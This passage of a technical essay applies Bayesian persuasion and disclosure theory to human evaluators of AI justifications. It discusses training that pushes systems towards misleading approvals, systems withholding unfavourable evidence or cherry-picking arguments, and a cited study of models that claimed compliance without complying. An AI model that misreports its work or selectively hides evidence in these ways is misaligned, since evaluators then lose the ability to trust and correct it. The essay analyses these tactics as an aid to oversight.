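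### Who pays for the wrong approvals

The evaluator's payoff depends only on her own verdicts, weighted her own way, so other people can be worse off even when she is not. The 30 innocent defendants whom the judge convicts would have been better off if the prosecutor had never investigated. Similarly, a customer who installs a wrong fix that the evaluator approved is not helped by her approving a right one that she would otherwise have rejected.

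Anyone who uses her approvals as labels for right answers gets 60 labels, half of them wrong. Her overall accuracy is 70% with or without the sender, so an audit that measured only accuracy would not detect the change.

More generally, under the optimal signal a share $1-t$ of her approvals are wrong, so anyone who relies on them is also relying on her threshold $t$. Someone who should install a fix only if it is 90% likely to work would be badly served by approvals given at a threshold of 0.5. If he knows what her approval means, he can refuse to act on it, so by Blackwell's result it can't leave him worse off in expectation. Training that simply rewards approval does not adjust for what her approval means.

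### A ceiling on deception

So far the sender has wanted approval for any answer, right or wrong. Suppose he is a saboteur who cares only about getting wrong answers approved. If the evaluator's model of him is correct, he can't get more of them approved than the original sender did, because he needs right answers to make the favourable message credible. The message raises her belief that an answer is right to 0.8 only if it accompanies at least four right answers for every wrong one. With 60 right answers, he can get at most 15 wrong ones approved.

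The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let $p$ be the prior probability that an answer is right. After any message $s$ that brings her posterior to at least $t$, the odds that the answer is right are at least $t$ to $1-t$. Therefore

$$P(\text{wrong and } s)\;\le\;\frac{1-t}{t}\,P(\text{right and } s).$$

Now add this up over all such messages. The probabilities on the right can't total more than $p$, since that is the probability of a right answer in the first place. Dividing by $1-p$, the probability of a wrong answer, gives

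$$P(\text{posterior}\ge t\mid \text{wrong})\;\le\;\frac{p\,(1-t)}{(1-p)\,t}.$$

The optimal signal's false-approval rate equals this ceiling, so no tighter bound is possible. If the prior is already at or above the threshold, the ceiling is 1 or more, so it gives her no protection.

The sender might hope to do better by presenting one fact after another and stopping as soon as the evaluator is convinced. Statisticians call this optional stopping. A researcher who keeps collecting data until the result looks good can reject true hypotheses much more often than a conventional test's stated error rate. An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits how often this can happen to a Bayesian who knows the probabilities involved.

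Let $L_n$ be the likelihood ratio of the first $n$ messages together. It starts at 1, and each new message $m$ multiplies it by $P(m\mid\text{right})/P(m\mid\text{wrong})$, where both probabilities take the earlier messages into account. If the answer is in fact wrong, the average of this multiplier is

$$\sum_m P(m\mid\text{wrong})\,\frac{P(m\mid\text{right})}{P(m\mid\text{wrong})}\;=\;\sum_m P(m\mid\text{right})\;=\;1,$$

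assuming that every message is possible in both states. A quantity like this, whose expected next value always equals its current value, is a martingale. Ville's inequality states that a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has a probability of at most $1/c$ of ever reaching $c$.

*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) gives a short proof. If we stop the process when the ratio first reaches $c$, or at the end of the conversation if it never does, the ratio at that moment still averages 1. The ratio can't be negative, so it can be $c$ or more at most $1/c$ of the time; otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1.

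For the evaluator to move from a prior of $p$ to a posterior of $t$, the likelihood ratio must reach the threshold odds divided by the prior odds. The reciprocal of this required ratio is the ceiling already derived, so a conversation of any length has the same limit as a single message. With a prior of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.99, the required ratio is 99, and at most 1 in 99 wrong answers can ever reach it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate chatbot users with this same prior and threshold in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*.

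Companies rely on the same inequality when they run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users. As *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) explains, an analyst who uses likelihood ratios this way can check the result after every observation without exceeding the promised false positive rate.

The true error rate can be well below the ceiling. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives the example of a test with a 5% ceiling that falsely rejects only 3.2% of the time. One reason is that evidence arrives in discrete pieces, so the ratio jumps past the threshold instead of landing exactly on it.

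For example, suppose an impartial source sends the evaluator facts one at a time. Each fact favours the answer with probability 0.6 if the answer is right and 0.4 if it is wrong, so each fact multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. Starting from even odds, she needs 12 more favourable facts than unfavourable ones to pass 0.99, which takes her to 0.992. Even with no limit on the number of facts, a wrong answer reaches that lead with probability only $(2/3)^{12}$, or about 0.8%. The sender's best possible signal could raise that only to 1.0%. A strict evaluator who knows how the sender selects his evidence therefore has little to fear from the selection.

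### Where the guarantee breaks down

These results require the evaluator to update by Bayes' rule, to know how probable each message is in each state, and to start from an accurate prior. If any of these conditions fails, evidence that is true and free can leave her worse off than no evidence.

Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, considers a broad class of updating rules that distort the Bayesian posterior in the same way whatever the signal. Only Bayes' rule in this class ensures that more information never hurts and is always strictly useful for some decision. Someone who consistently overreacts to evidence, for instance, may do better to avoid it.

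An evaluator who applies Bayes' rule correctly can still lose if she puts the wrong numbers into it. Suppose she believes that the favourable message accompanies 3/7 of wrong answers, but the sender attaches it to all of them. She approves all 100 answers and is correct about 30, when she could have been correct about 70 by ignoring him and rejecting them all. The ceiling of 3/7 doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the signal she believes he is using. People make the same kind of error when they treat hand-picked facts as random ones.

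Even a tiny error of this kind makes her worse off under the optimal signal, because that signal leaves her exactly at her threshold. If 31 wrong answers get the favourable message when she thinks 30 do, she is correct 69 times instead of 70. Ordinary justifications leave more room for error. The evaluator with a threshold of 0.8 estimated that 20% of wrong answers come with a good justification, but the true figure could be as high as 30% before she would do better to ignore justifications.

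The evaluator can partly test her model by counting messages, even if she doesn't know which answers are right. If she expects 60 favourable messages out of 100 and gets 100, her model is wrong. But a sender could pass this test by sending the favourable message for 60 answers chosen at random. She would then approve 18 right answers and 42 wrong ones, and only 46 of her 100 verdicts would be correct.

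In a conversation, the evaluator also has to know how the sender will respond to what she says. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that the stopping principle behind Ville's inequality allows an analyst to stop or continue, but not to change the later experiment. The sender can change course as often as he likes without invalidating the inequality, but only if her model already includes how he would do it.

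Even with a correct model, the ceiling holds only on average. Suppose that 35 of the 70 wrong answers fail on common inputs and 35 only on rare ones, and that a test suite of common inputs catches all of the first group but lets through 30 of the second. The overall false-approval rate is 3/7, which is within the ceiling, but the rate for answers that fail only on rare inputs is 30/35, or 86%. Hendriksen and colleagues point out more generally that when a hypothesis covers several possibilities, the bound holds on average over the prior for those possibilities and may fail for any one of them. Similarly, when an evaluator isn't sure what kind of sender she faces, the ceiling holds on average over the senders she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, but a particular sender may exceed it.

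### When sender and receiver have different priors

An inaccurate prior has a different effect. Suppose the evaluator with a threshold of 0.8 thinks that 60% of answers are right when only 40% are. A signal designed around her prior lets through 3/8 of wrong answers. Out of 200 answers, she approves all 80 right ones and 45 of the 120 wrong ones.

The ceiling of 3/8 still holds, because it depends on her prior and on how the sender treats wrong answers, not on how many wrong answers there are. But 36% of her approvals are now wrong, although her threshold was supposed to limit that share to 20%. She loses 180 points from the 45 wrong approvals, whereas she would have lost 80 by rejecting everything.

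*Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a sender and a receiver who openly disagree about the prior but agree on how probable each result is in each state. Both update by Bayes' rule, and each expects their own posteriors to average to their own prior. However, the sender may expect the receiver's posteriors to average to something other than the receiver's prior. The disagreement changes how often the sender expects each result, so he can pick an investigation whose favourable results he thinks are more likely than the receiver does. It doesn't give him any new ways to move the receiver's beliefs.

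In their main example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's value to the bureaucrat's agency is 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. The bureaucrat puts in effort equal to the value he expects, which is 1.7. If the value were fully revealed, the politician would expect his effort to fall to 1.1 on average.

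She does better with a pilot study that reveals only whether the value is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, he considers 2 five times as likely as 1, and his effort rises to about 1.83. She gives the study a 0.9 probability of ruling out 1.5, so she expects an average effort of 1.8. He gives it only 0.6, so he expects an average of 1.7, the same as before.

Whether the study harms the evaluator depends on whose prior is closer to the truth, and Alonso and Câmara take no position on that. In their model, his payoff is the project's value times his effort, minus half the square of his effort. By his own prior, the study raises his expected payoff slightly, from 1.445 to 1.458. If the politician's prior is correct, the study lowers it from 0.425 to 0.342, because the evaluator works harder after a favourable result, which usually occurs when the value is 1. He can lose in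 this way even though he has seen true evidence, understood exactly how the study worked and applied Bayes' rule correctly.

With a common prior, the politician couldn't have gained, because her payoff is linear in the receiver's expectation. Alonso and Câmara show that once priors differ, the sender gains for almost every pair of priors, even if the two parties want opposite things. This result requires at least three states and a receiver whose action depends smoothly on the expected value of some quantity. With only two states, such as right and wrong, a sender who wants a higher average score gains only if the sender thinks the answer is more likely to be right than the evaluator does.

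Alonso and Câmara suggest that such disagreements can arise when there are no records to settle the matter. They can also arise when the receiver doesn't realise that the sender knew something before he chose the investigation. An evaluator who reviews a new system's answers to unfamiliar questions may have both problems. She has no track record to base a prior on, and the system may have information about its own accuracy that she lacks.

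## Whether a trained AI can commit to how it reports

The prosecutor gets 60 convictions out of 100 because he has to report whatever his investigation finds. When the shoe size doesn't match, he would rather claim that it does, or keep quiet. If the law allowed that, the judge would know, and a reported match would no longer convince her. His advantage therefore depends on commitment. The judge knows which signal he chose, and he can't depart from it once he has seen the result.

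No such law binds an AI system, so how much its evaluator can lose depends on whether she can check what it tells her and how much she knows about what it leaves out.

### The same answers without commitment

In the earlier example, the AI system gives 30 right answers out of 100, and the evaluator approves at a posterior of 0.5 or more. Suppose the sender wants approval whether or not an answer is right, and chooses his message after learning which it is.

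Economists call the sender's messages cheap talk when the evaluator can't check anything he says. If some message convinced her, he would attach it to all 100 answers. Only 30 of them are right, so she would be wrong to believe it. No message can therefore convince her, and she rejects every answer, including the 30 right ones.

Cheap talk can still carry information when the two sides' interests partly agree, as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982. In their model, a listener tries to match her action to the truth, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the speaker wants her action to be 0.05 higher than the truth. She can't trust an exact number from him, because he would exaggerate. But he can credibly tell her whether the truth is below 2/15, between 2/15 and 7/15, or above 7/15, because moving her up a whole interval would raise her action further than he wants. A sender who wants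 every answer approved has no such reason to avoid exaggerating.

Now suppose that the sender can't lie but may withhold evidence. For each right answer, he has a proof that the evaluator can confirm in a minute, and no such proof exists for wrong answers. He shows all 30 proofs. She concludes that the other 70 answers are wrong and rejects them.

| What the sender can do | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
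|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to a signal in advance | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Show or withhold proof | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Say anything | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The evaluator does best when the sender has proof but cannot commit to how he reports. The sender does best when he can commit, and worst when he can say whatever he likes.

### How silence comes to mean bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a more general version of the argument about proof in 1981. Suppose the system tests every answer, and the results put the probability that the answer is right at 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 or 0, each equally often. The sender can show a result or withhold it, but he can't fake one. The evaluator scores each answer with her posterior probability that it is right, and the sender wants high scores.

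If the sender never showed a result, the evaluator would score every answer at the average, 0.45. He would then do better to show the results of 0.9 and 0.6. A missing result would then have to be 0.3 or 0, so she would score it at 0.15. That would give him a reason to show the 0.3s as well, after which a missing result could only be 0. Economists call this process unravelling. It happens only if the sender gains whenever her score rises and the evaluator knows that he has a result to show.

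An evaluator who only approves or rejects doesn't meet the first requirement. With a threshold of 0.5, she approves the answers at 0.9 and 0.6 and rejects silence, so the sender has no reason to show her the answers at 0.3. Withholding them does her no harm, since she would have rejected them anyway.

The harm arises when the system's record is good enough to win approval without evidence. Suppose that 90 out of 100 answers are correct, the evaluator's threshold for approval is 0.8, and the sender has a proof for every correct answer. If she approves answers without proof, he has no need to show any. She then learns nothing from his silence, so her belief stays at 0.9 and she is right to approve, but all 10 wrong answers pass. If she instead rejects answers without proof, he proves all 90 correct ones, and she is right to reject the rest. Each pattern is stable once both sides expect it.

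Unravelling also stops if the evaluator can't tell whether the sender has anything to show, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose the system tests only 40 of its 80 answers, and each of the four results comes up 10 times. If the system withholds the 0.3s and the 0s, 60 answers come with no result. About 18 of the 40 untested answers are right, along with 3 of the 0.3s, so the evaluator should score an answer with no result at 21/60, or 0.35. The system still scores higher by withholding a 0.3 and showing a 0.6, so unravelling stops there and the bad results stay hidden among the untested answers.

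The same thing can happen with a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the system with 90 right answers has conclusive evidence, for or against, on half of its answers, and the threshold is again 0.8. The system shows the evidence for 45 right answers and withholds the evidence against five wrong ones. Of the 55 answers that remain, 45 are right, which is 82%, so the evaluator approves them all, including the five that the system had evidence against.

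With a record of $p$ and a threshold of $t$, she should reject silence only if the share of answers on which the system has evidence exceeds

$$\frac{p-t}{p\,(1-t)},$$

which here is 5/9. She can use this only if she knows the share. In the caching example, she would need to know whether the system had read the error logs before it pointed to the coincidence of dates.

Even when silence should make people suspicious, they often aren't suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple laboratory disclosure game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were too trusting when a sender disclosed nothing, at least without repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and their predictions closely matched how much they withheld, so they seem to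 have withheld because they expected it to work. Field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades have also found incomplete unravelling.

This mistake can lead an approve-or-reject evaluator to approve every wrong answer. If the sender proves all 90 right answers in the 90-out-of-100 case, silence means that an answer is wrong. An evaluator who ignores the silence still gives each of the other 10 a 0.9 probability of being right and approves them all. She also seldom learns that an answer she approved was wrong, so she gets little feedback that might correct her.

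### Senders who can commit only some of the time

Commitment can also be partial. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, analyse a sender who announces a plan for what to say in each state. His message follows the plan with some probability, which measures his credibility. Otherwise he learns the state and says whatever suits him. The receiver sees the plan and the message, but not whether the message followed the plan.

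Suppose first that she can't check his messages. Whenever he is free to depart from the plan, he sends the favourable message. In the example with 30 right answers, she acts on that message as long as he sends it for no more than 3/7 of the wrong ones. If he is free at most 3/7 of the time, he can compensate by announcing a stricter plan, and he still gets all 60 approvals. At the limit of 3/7 (a credibility of 4/7), the plan has to be completely honest. If he is free more often than that, no plan is honest enough, and his approvals fall from 60 to none.

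In general, the sender needs a credibility of at least one minus the false-approval rate of the optimal signal. If the evaluator's threshold is 0.9 instead of 0.5, this minimum is 20/21, so she should ignore any source that departs from its plan more than about 5% of the time.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) shows that such collapses are common. If a sender who cares only about the receiver's action can ever benefit from persuasion, then at some prior and some level of credibility, he loses a large part of his payoff when his credibility falls even slightly.

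They also find that a receiver can gain from trusting the sender less. In their example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and the firm at first thinks the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, nothing if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is bad, and 1 otherwise. The head of state commissions a report from the central bank but may be able to interfere with it.

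If she can't interfere, she commissions a vague report that leaves the firm 75% sure one way or the other. The firm invests 1.5 on average and expects a profit of 1/4, the same as it would have expected without the report. If she can interfere a third of the time, a vague report no longer persuades the firm to make the large investment, so she commissions one that reveals everything. The firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. If she can interfere more often than that, even a fully revealing report can't persuade the firm to make the large investment, and she settles for a guaranteed investment of 1.

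The firm gains because it has a middle option. An evaluator who can only approve or reject reaches 70 correct verdicts whether the sender's credibility is 1, 4/7 or 0. An evaluator who could also approve an answer for a limited trial might do better with a less credible sender.

Partial commitment has the opposite effect when she can check what he shows her. His best plan is then to withhold the proof for right answers, so that she also approves some wrong answers that come without proof. But whenever he is free to depart from the plan, he shows the proof, because proof always wins approval. This leaves fewer right answers among those without proof. In the example, once his credibility falls below 0.7, answers without proof no longer convince her, so he proves every right answer and she makes no mistakes.

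In a 2019 working paper, Fréchette and colleagues tested these predictions on 384 undergraduates at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver won $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender won $2 if the receiver guessed red. The sender set how often to send each message for each colour, and the receiver saw these settings. These settings were binding with probability 20%, 80% or 100%. Senders could send any message in half the sessions, but in the rest they could only name the true colour or send a neutral message.

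Subjects played 25 rounds with changing partners and full feedback, and the analysis used the last ten. Informativeness here is the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would have made. It is 0 if the messages are useless to such a guesser and 1 if they always reveal the colour.

| Chance that the plan is binding | Checkable messages, predicted | Checkable messages, observed | Uncheckable messages, predicted | Uncheckable messages, observed |
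|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

More commitment made uncheckable messages more informative and checkable messages less informative, as the theory predicts. Receivers also took the level of commitment into account. Their guesses closely followed the sender's plan when it was fully binding, but they largely ignored it when it was binding only 20% of the time.

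The sizes of the effects were further from the theory's predictions. With full commitment, the sender can reach the same result under either rule, so the two figures in the last row should have matched. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to senders who behaved as if they had no commitment. They revealed too much when receivers could check their messages and claimed too much when receivers couldn't.

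The results support the theory's account of what commitment does, but they don't show how well an AI system would exploit commitment. The students had 25 rounds to learn, and a system trained on a very large number of judgements could get much closer to the optimum. Their receivers could also see the sender's plan and found out after every round whether they had guessed correctly, advantages that an AI system's evaluator usually lacks.

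### Senders who already know the answer

In the standard model, the sender chooses his signal before he has any private information about the state. A language model may contain information about whether its answer is right before it justifies that answer. Does this difference rule out the prosecutor's strategy?

The prosecutor can still get 60 convictions if he already knows who is guilty but must order a test in public and report the result. Suppose the judge expects the shoe-size comparison every time, and would take any other choice as a sign of innocence unless the test proved guilt. For a guilty defendant, the comparison always produces a match and a conviction, so the prosecutor has no reason to order a DNA test instead. For an innocent one, it gives him a 3/7 chance of a conviction, and no other test would do better. He therefore orders the comparison for everybody.

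The result depends on what the judge expects. If she took anything short of a DNA test as a sign of innocence, the prosecutor would order the DNA test for guilty defendants, and she would make no mistakes. In *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, Jiang (2024) finds that several outcomes are also possible when the sender has partial information. If tests are free and the receiver has only two actions, a standard way of excluding implausible beliefs still leaves a range of outcomes. In all of them, a bad result proves that the state is bad, but a good result doesn't necessarily prove that it is good.

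When the receiver's response rises smoothly with her belief, the sender's private information tends to help her. Jiang describes work by Jonas Hedlund in which more confident senders choose more revealing tests to set themselves apart, so the receiver also learns from the choice of test. Jiang finds that this separation can fail when testing is costly. If good news costs much more to produce than bad news, confident senders expect to pay the most for a thorough test. They may then choose the same test as everyone else, and the receiver can learn less than she would have from a sender who had no private information.

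Bayesian persuasion can still apply when a model already knows the answer. It matters more whether the model can suppress or alter a test's result after the test has run. An AI system that runs a test suite and then writes its own summary of the results can do both, unless the evaluator also gets the full log.

### What fixed weights provide

A deployed language model arguably does commit. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same from one conversation to the next. Together with the settings for drawing its outputs, they determine how probable each justification is for each question. That rule is a signal in the technical sense, and it exists before anyone asks the question. A human adviser may behave differently when the stakes rise, but a developer can test a model on a thousand old questions with known answers and count how often it confidently justifies a wrong answer.

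But commitment also requires the receiver to know the signal, and the evaluator sees only the messages. She could estimate, to within five percentage points, how often wrong answers get the favourable message, but she would need about 380 wrong answers. If 30 in 100 answers are right, she would have to check about 540 to find that many. That is about two years' work if each check takes most of a day. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model, and even for the old model the estimate might not apply to other kinds of question.

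Counting messages is only a partial test of her model, but it takes much less work. *Credible Persuasion*, a 2022 paper by Xiao Lin and Ce Liu, bases a weaker form of commitment on these counts. The receiver sees how often the sender sends each message but not how he assigns them. The sender may therefore switch to any other signal with the same message frequencies, and his original signal is credible if no such switch would benefit him.

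The optimal signal passes this test when the sender cares only about the number of approvals. He has 60 favourable messages to send, and each earns one approval whether the answer is right or wrong. If he slightly prefers to have right answers approved, he has a reason to keep those messages on the right answers. But if he slightly prefers to have wrong answers approved, he moves the messages to wrong answers, and she should stop believing them.

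Even if the evaluator knew the signal, the way training selects it would create a further difficulty. A committed sender admits that 40 answers are wrong so that the evaluator will trust his favourable message on the other 60. Training on approval typically scores one output at a time. Each of those 40 admissions is rejected, while the favourable message would have been approved. So if the system can attach that message to any answer, training pushes it towards doing so for all 100. An evaluator who still trusts the message approves 70 wrong answers, and once she notices, she rejects everything. In this respect training resembles a sender with no commitment, even though it produces a fixed rule.

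Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, connect commitment to this uneven treatment of similar cases. They show that with finitely many states and actions, apart from special cases, commitment has no value to the sender exactly when some optimal signal gives every state a single message. The prosecutor's signal instead splits innocent defendants between two results. Similarly, a school that benefits from committing to a grading policy must prefer to grade unfairly, giving different grades to equally good students. Without commitment, the school would be tempted to raise the lower of those grades.

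Something closer to commitment can arise over a longer period. Developers compare whole models as well as scoring single outputs, and customers may abandon a model whose justifications keep misleading them. This selects among reporting rules by their effect on trust, as a committed sender would. Lipnowski and colleagues list repeated interaction among the arrangements economists have shown can sustain some commitment. In this case, repeated interaction works only as fast as customers discover the errors.

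Designers can also build in commitment. In *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), a small "advisor" model sends signals to a larger model to improve its responses. The advisor's signalling rule is fixed and announced to the larger model before the advisor sends any signals. This satisfies the commitment assumption, because the same people control both models and the advisor is meant to help. An evaluator who reads a commercial system's justifications usually gets no such announcement.

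Most justifications, then, seem to be a mixture of the cases without commitment. The facts that the evaluator can check resemble Dye's case, since she doesn't know what else the system found. The system's statements about how thoroughly it looked are cheap talk unless she has a record of what it did. The standard model still gives an upper limit on what a sender can gain from an informed evaluator, but it probably doesn't describe what training on approval produces.

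### The claim that training finds the optimal signal

Shin (2026) takes the opposite view in *The Compliance Gap*, a single-author preprint, arguing that RLHF shapes what a model says into a "persuasion-optimal signal". The experiments test whether models follow instructions about how to do a task. In the main experiment, a user tells an AI system to open 50 files one at a time. When the instruction was given without further emphasis, six models from 2024 and 2025 agreed to it at least 90% of the time but followed it in none of 60 sessions.

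Shin argues that RLHF rewards text rather than behaviour, so models learn to say that they comply. The pattern across tasks partly fits this. The models complied 97% of the time when told to write down a reason for each decision, which shows in the text, but only 4% of the time when told to mask personal data before starting the analysis.

These results are good evidence that a system's account of its own procedure can be worthless, but they don't show that the account is an optimal signal. Shin doesn't specify the users' prior or threshold, which are needed to calculate the optimal signal. If a model agrees whether or not it complies, its agreement gives the user no information. When users already trust the model enough to accept its work, an uninformative signal is optimal for a committed sender, but cheap talk also predicts one. Nine people who saw only the text failed, by majority vote,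 to identify any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied. Shin cites this result first as the noise that cheap talk produces and then as the mark of successful persuasion.

An experiment with sceptical users could distinguish a system that persuades optimally from one that has merely learned to sound compliant. The optimal persuader would volunteer some of its failures, just often enough to make its other claims believable, while the compliant-sounding system would keep agreeing to everything.

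Shin also presents a theorem that the gap is inevitable when the reward depends only on text. It states that for any model with the highest possible reward, another with the same reward would serve the user better. But if several models tie on reward, the reward doesn't push training towards the worst of them, so something else must, such as the convenience of reading all the files in one step. When Shin removed the tools that made this possible, compliance rose from 0% to about 75%, and a single corrective prompt restored it in all 30 sessions.

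Another, more basic doubt about applying the theory to AI is that a developer chooses what to reward, whereas a judge has to take the prosecutor's aims as given. A developer who wants full disclosure could penalise the system heavily for withholding anything, but only if somebody can detect the withholding. In the caching example, the developer would need to know that the error logs contained something more important than the coincidence of dates, and a developer who knew that would hardly need the justification.

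Rewarding the system for making the evaluator more certain, in either direction, has a similar weakness. This reward gives the sender a convex payoff, so he would disclose everything in the standard model, which assumes that the evaluator knows his signal. If she doesn't, he can earn the same reward by overstating weak evidence.

The mathematics of Bayesian persuasion doesn't require messages to be literally true, so it also applies to an AI that makes false statements. This addresses the other part of the doubt, that the theory only concerns which truths to reveal, while the harder problem with AI is getting it to tell the truth at all. The doubt is partly right, since the prosecutor never falsifies a result. But suppose the evaluator knows that the system writes "I have verified this" on every right answer and on 3/7 of the wrong ones. The sentence then has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in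 favor of the answer being right, whether or not the system verified anything. A false statement misleads her only when she is mistaken about how often it accompanies wrong answers. The same is true of a carefully chosen fact, although she can confirm the fact and may feel safer for having done so.

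## Choosing among many facts and many interpretations

How badly a selected fact misleads an evaluator depends largely on how many facts the sender examined before he found it, and he has no reason to tell her how many.

Suppose he looks for a favourable argument by trying one line of inquiry after another. Each try produces a favourable argument with probability 0.8 if the answer is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, whatever happened on the other tries. A sender who tries once and reports the result gives her the likelihood ratio of 4 that she is used to. Now let him make $n$ tries, show her one success and keep quiet about everything else. He has something to show unless every try fails, so the likelihood ratio of what she sees is

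$$\frac{1-0.2^n}{1-0.8^n}.$$

| Tries | Right answers with something to show | Wrong answers with something to show | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 2.67 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 67% | 1.49 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 89% | 1.12 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 99% | 1.01 |

Extra tries do little for right answers, most of which had a good argument at the first attempt. They mainly help the wrong ones.

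Suppose the evaluator has a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the sender makes ten tries, and every statement the sender shows her is true. If she is naive, she multiplies her odds by 4, arrives at about 0.63 and approves. The correct posterior is about 0.32, barely above her prior. Out of 100 answers, she approves about 92, including about 62 of the 70 wrong ones, so only about 38 of her verdicts are correct. She would have got 70 right by rejecting every answer unread.

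The prosecutor got 60 approvals, the most he could get from a judge who understood what he was doing. That limit holds only when the evaluator is informed, and this evaluator has the wrong value of $n$.

An informed evaluator with the same prior and threshold needs a likelihood ratio of at least 7/3. She should approve if the sender tried twice, but not if he tried three times, because the ratio is then only 2.03. If she could count his tries, he would stop at two and get 54 approvals. If she can't, he gains from each further try as long as a success would convince her. She should expect this and reject every answer, including the right ones.

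The sender's search also produces evidence that the evaluator never sees. On a typical wrong answer, ten tries give two successes and eight failures. Together these have a likelihood ratio of $4^2/4^8$, or 1/4096, which would have convinced her that the answer was wrong. More searching makes his full record more informative, even though it makes the argument he chooses to show her less so.

The example is especially bad for her for two reasons. First, the tries are independent. If all ten were variations on a single argument, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the ratio would stay closer to 4. Second, wrong answers yield a favourable argument quite often. If they did so only once in a thousand tries, the ratio after ten tries would still be about 100, so evidence that rarely turns up by luck can remain strong even after a fair amount of searching.

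Searching also takes resources. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) points out that few economic models of persuasion consider the resources needed to produce persuasive messages, and treats the computing resources needed to find them as an important part of the total. A human advocate who has to read two years of complaints for each extra try may stop early, but an AI system that can draft and discard justifications with little effort has less reason to stop.

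### Whether people allow for what they don't see

The naive evaluator's mistake is selection neglect, which means treating selected evidence as if it were a random sample. Enke (2020, *What You See Is All There Is*) measured this mistake in a laboratory at the University of Bonn, using numbers instead of arguments so that there was a clear correct answer.

A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerised source then showed her all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as her guess. If there were fewer than three, it added others to make three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

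In one task, the first number was 150. Most people guessed that the average was above 100, and the source then showed them 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130. The source also held back two numbers, which it would have shown if they were above 100, so each must have been 50, 70 or 90. A careful participant counts each as 70 and estimates an average of 110 for all six.

A control group saw a 70 in place of each missing number, so they had the same information but nothing to infer. Their average estimate was 109.8. The group with the missing numbers averaged 119.4, about halfway between the correct answer and the answer that ignores the missing numbers.

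Enke scores neglect from 0 (the correct estimate) to 1 (the average of the visible numbers). Across all eight tasks, the missing numbers raised average neglect by 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the statistical method. Only about half of the participants answered consistently enough to classify, but 87% of those either corrected fully for the selection or ignored it completely, so few of them were near the average.

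Most participants could do the arithmetic. When Enke asked for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% answered correctly. Participants seem to have neglected the missing numbers because those numbers never came to mind. A one-line hint to pay attention to them cut average neglect from 0.5 to 0.3. In another version, the source left numbers out at random, so there was no selection to correct for, but many participants still averaged only the numbers on the screen.

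Harder arithmetic increased neglect, even when it didn't involve the missing numbers. In two versions of the task, every missing number was a 70, but some participants saw 130 four times while others saw 150, 104, 148 and 114. Neglect was lower by 0.2 to 0.3 in the group with the simple numbers. An evaluator who has to follow a technical justification may have the same problem, because the effort of understanding what she is shown may keep her from asking what is missing. Feedback didn't reduce neglect. Participants who had already done six tasks, and had learned the true average each time, showed as much neglect as the rest.

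The setting was artificial, and the source followed a fixed rule without trying to persuade anyone. But the participants knew exactly how the source chose and how many numbers it had left out, which most evaluators don't know. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also reports strong evidence of selection neglect, in an investment game where people learned from others' outcomes. The neglect was more severe when the other players were more sophisticated, and milder when the players' information was more correlated.

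The mix of naive and informed evaluators matters for a system that learns from approval. Suppose half of the evaluators in the ten-try example are naive and half are informed. The naive evaluators approve 92 answers in 100 and the informed ones approve none, for an average of 46. The informed evaluators' scepticism doesn't discourage the sender from searching, because they can't see how many tries he made and would reject his answers even if he had made fewer. Each further try still wins him more approvals from the naive evaluators.

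### When a weak argument counts against the claim

Listeners sometimes treat a weak argument for a claim as a reason to doubt it. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. If a prosecutor calls only one witness, who gives circumstantial evidence, a juror may come to think the defendant is more likely to be innocent, because a prosecutor with stronger evidence would have presented it.

This can be the right inference. Suppose a strong argument exists for 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and a weak argument exists for 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, regardless of whether a strong one exists. The sender shows the strong argument if he has it and the weak one otherwise.

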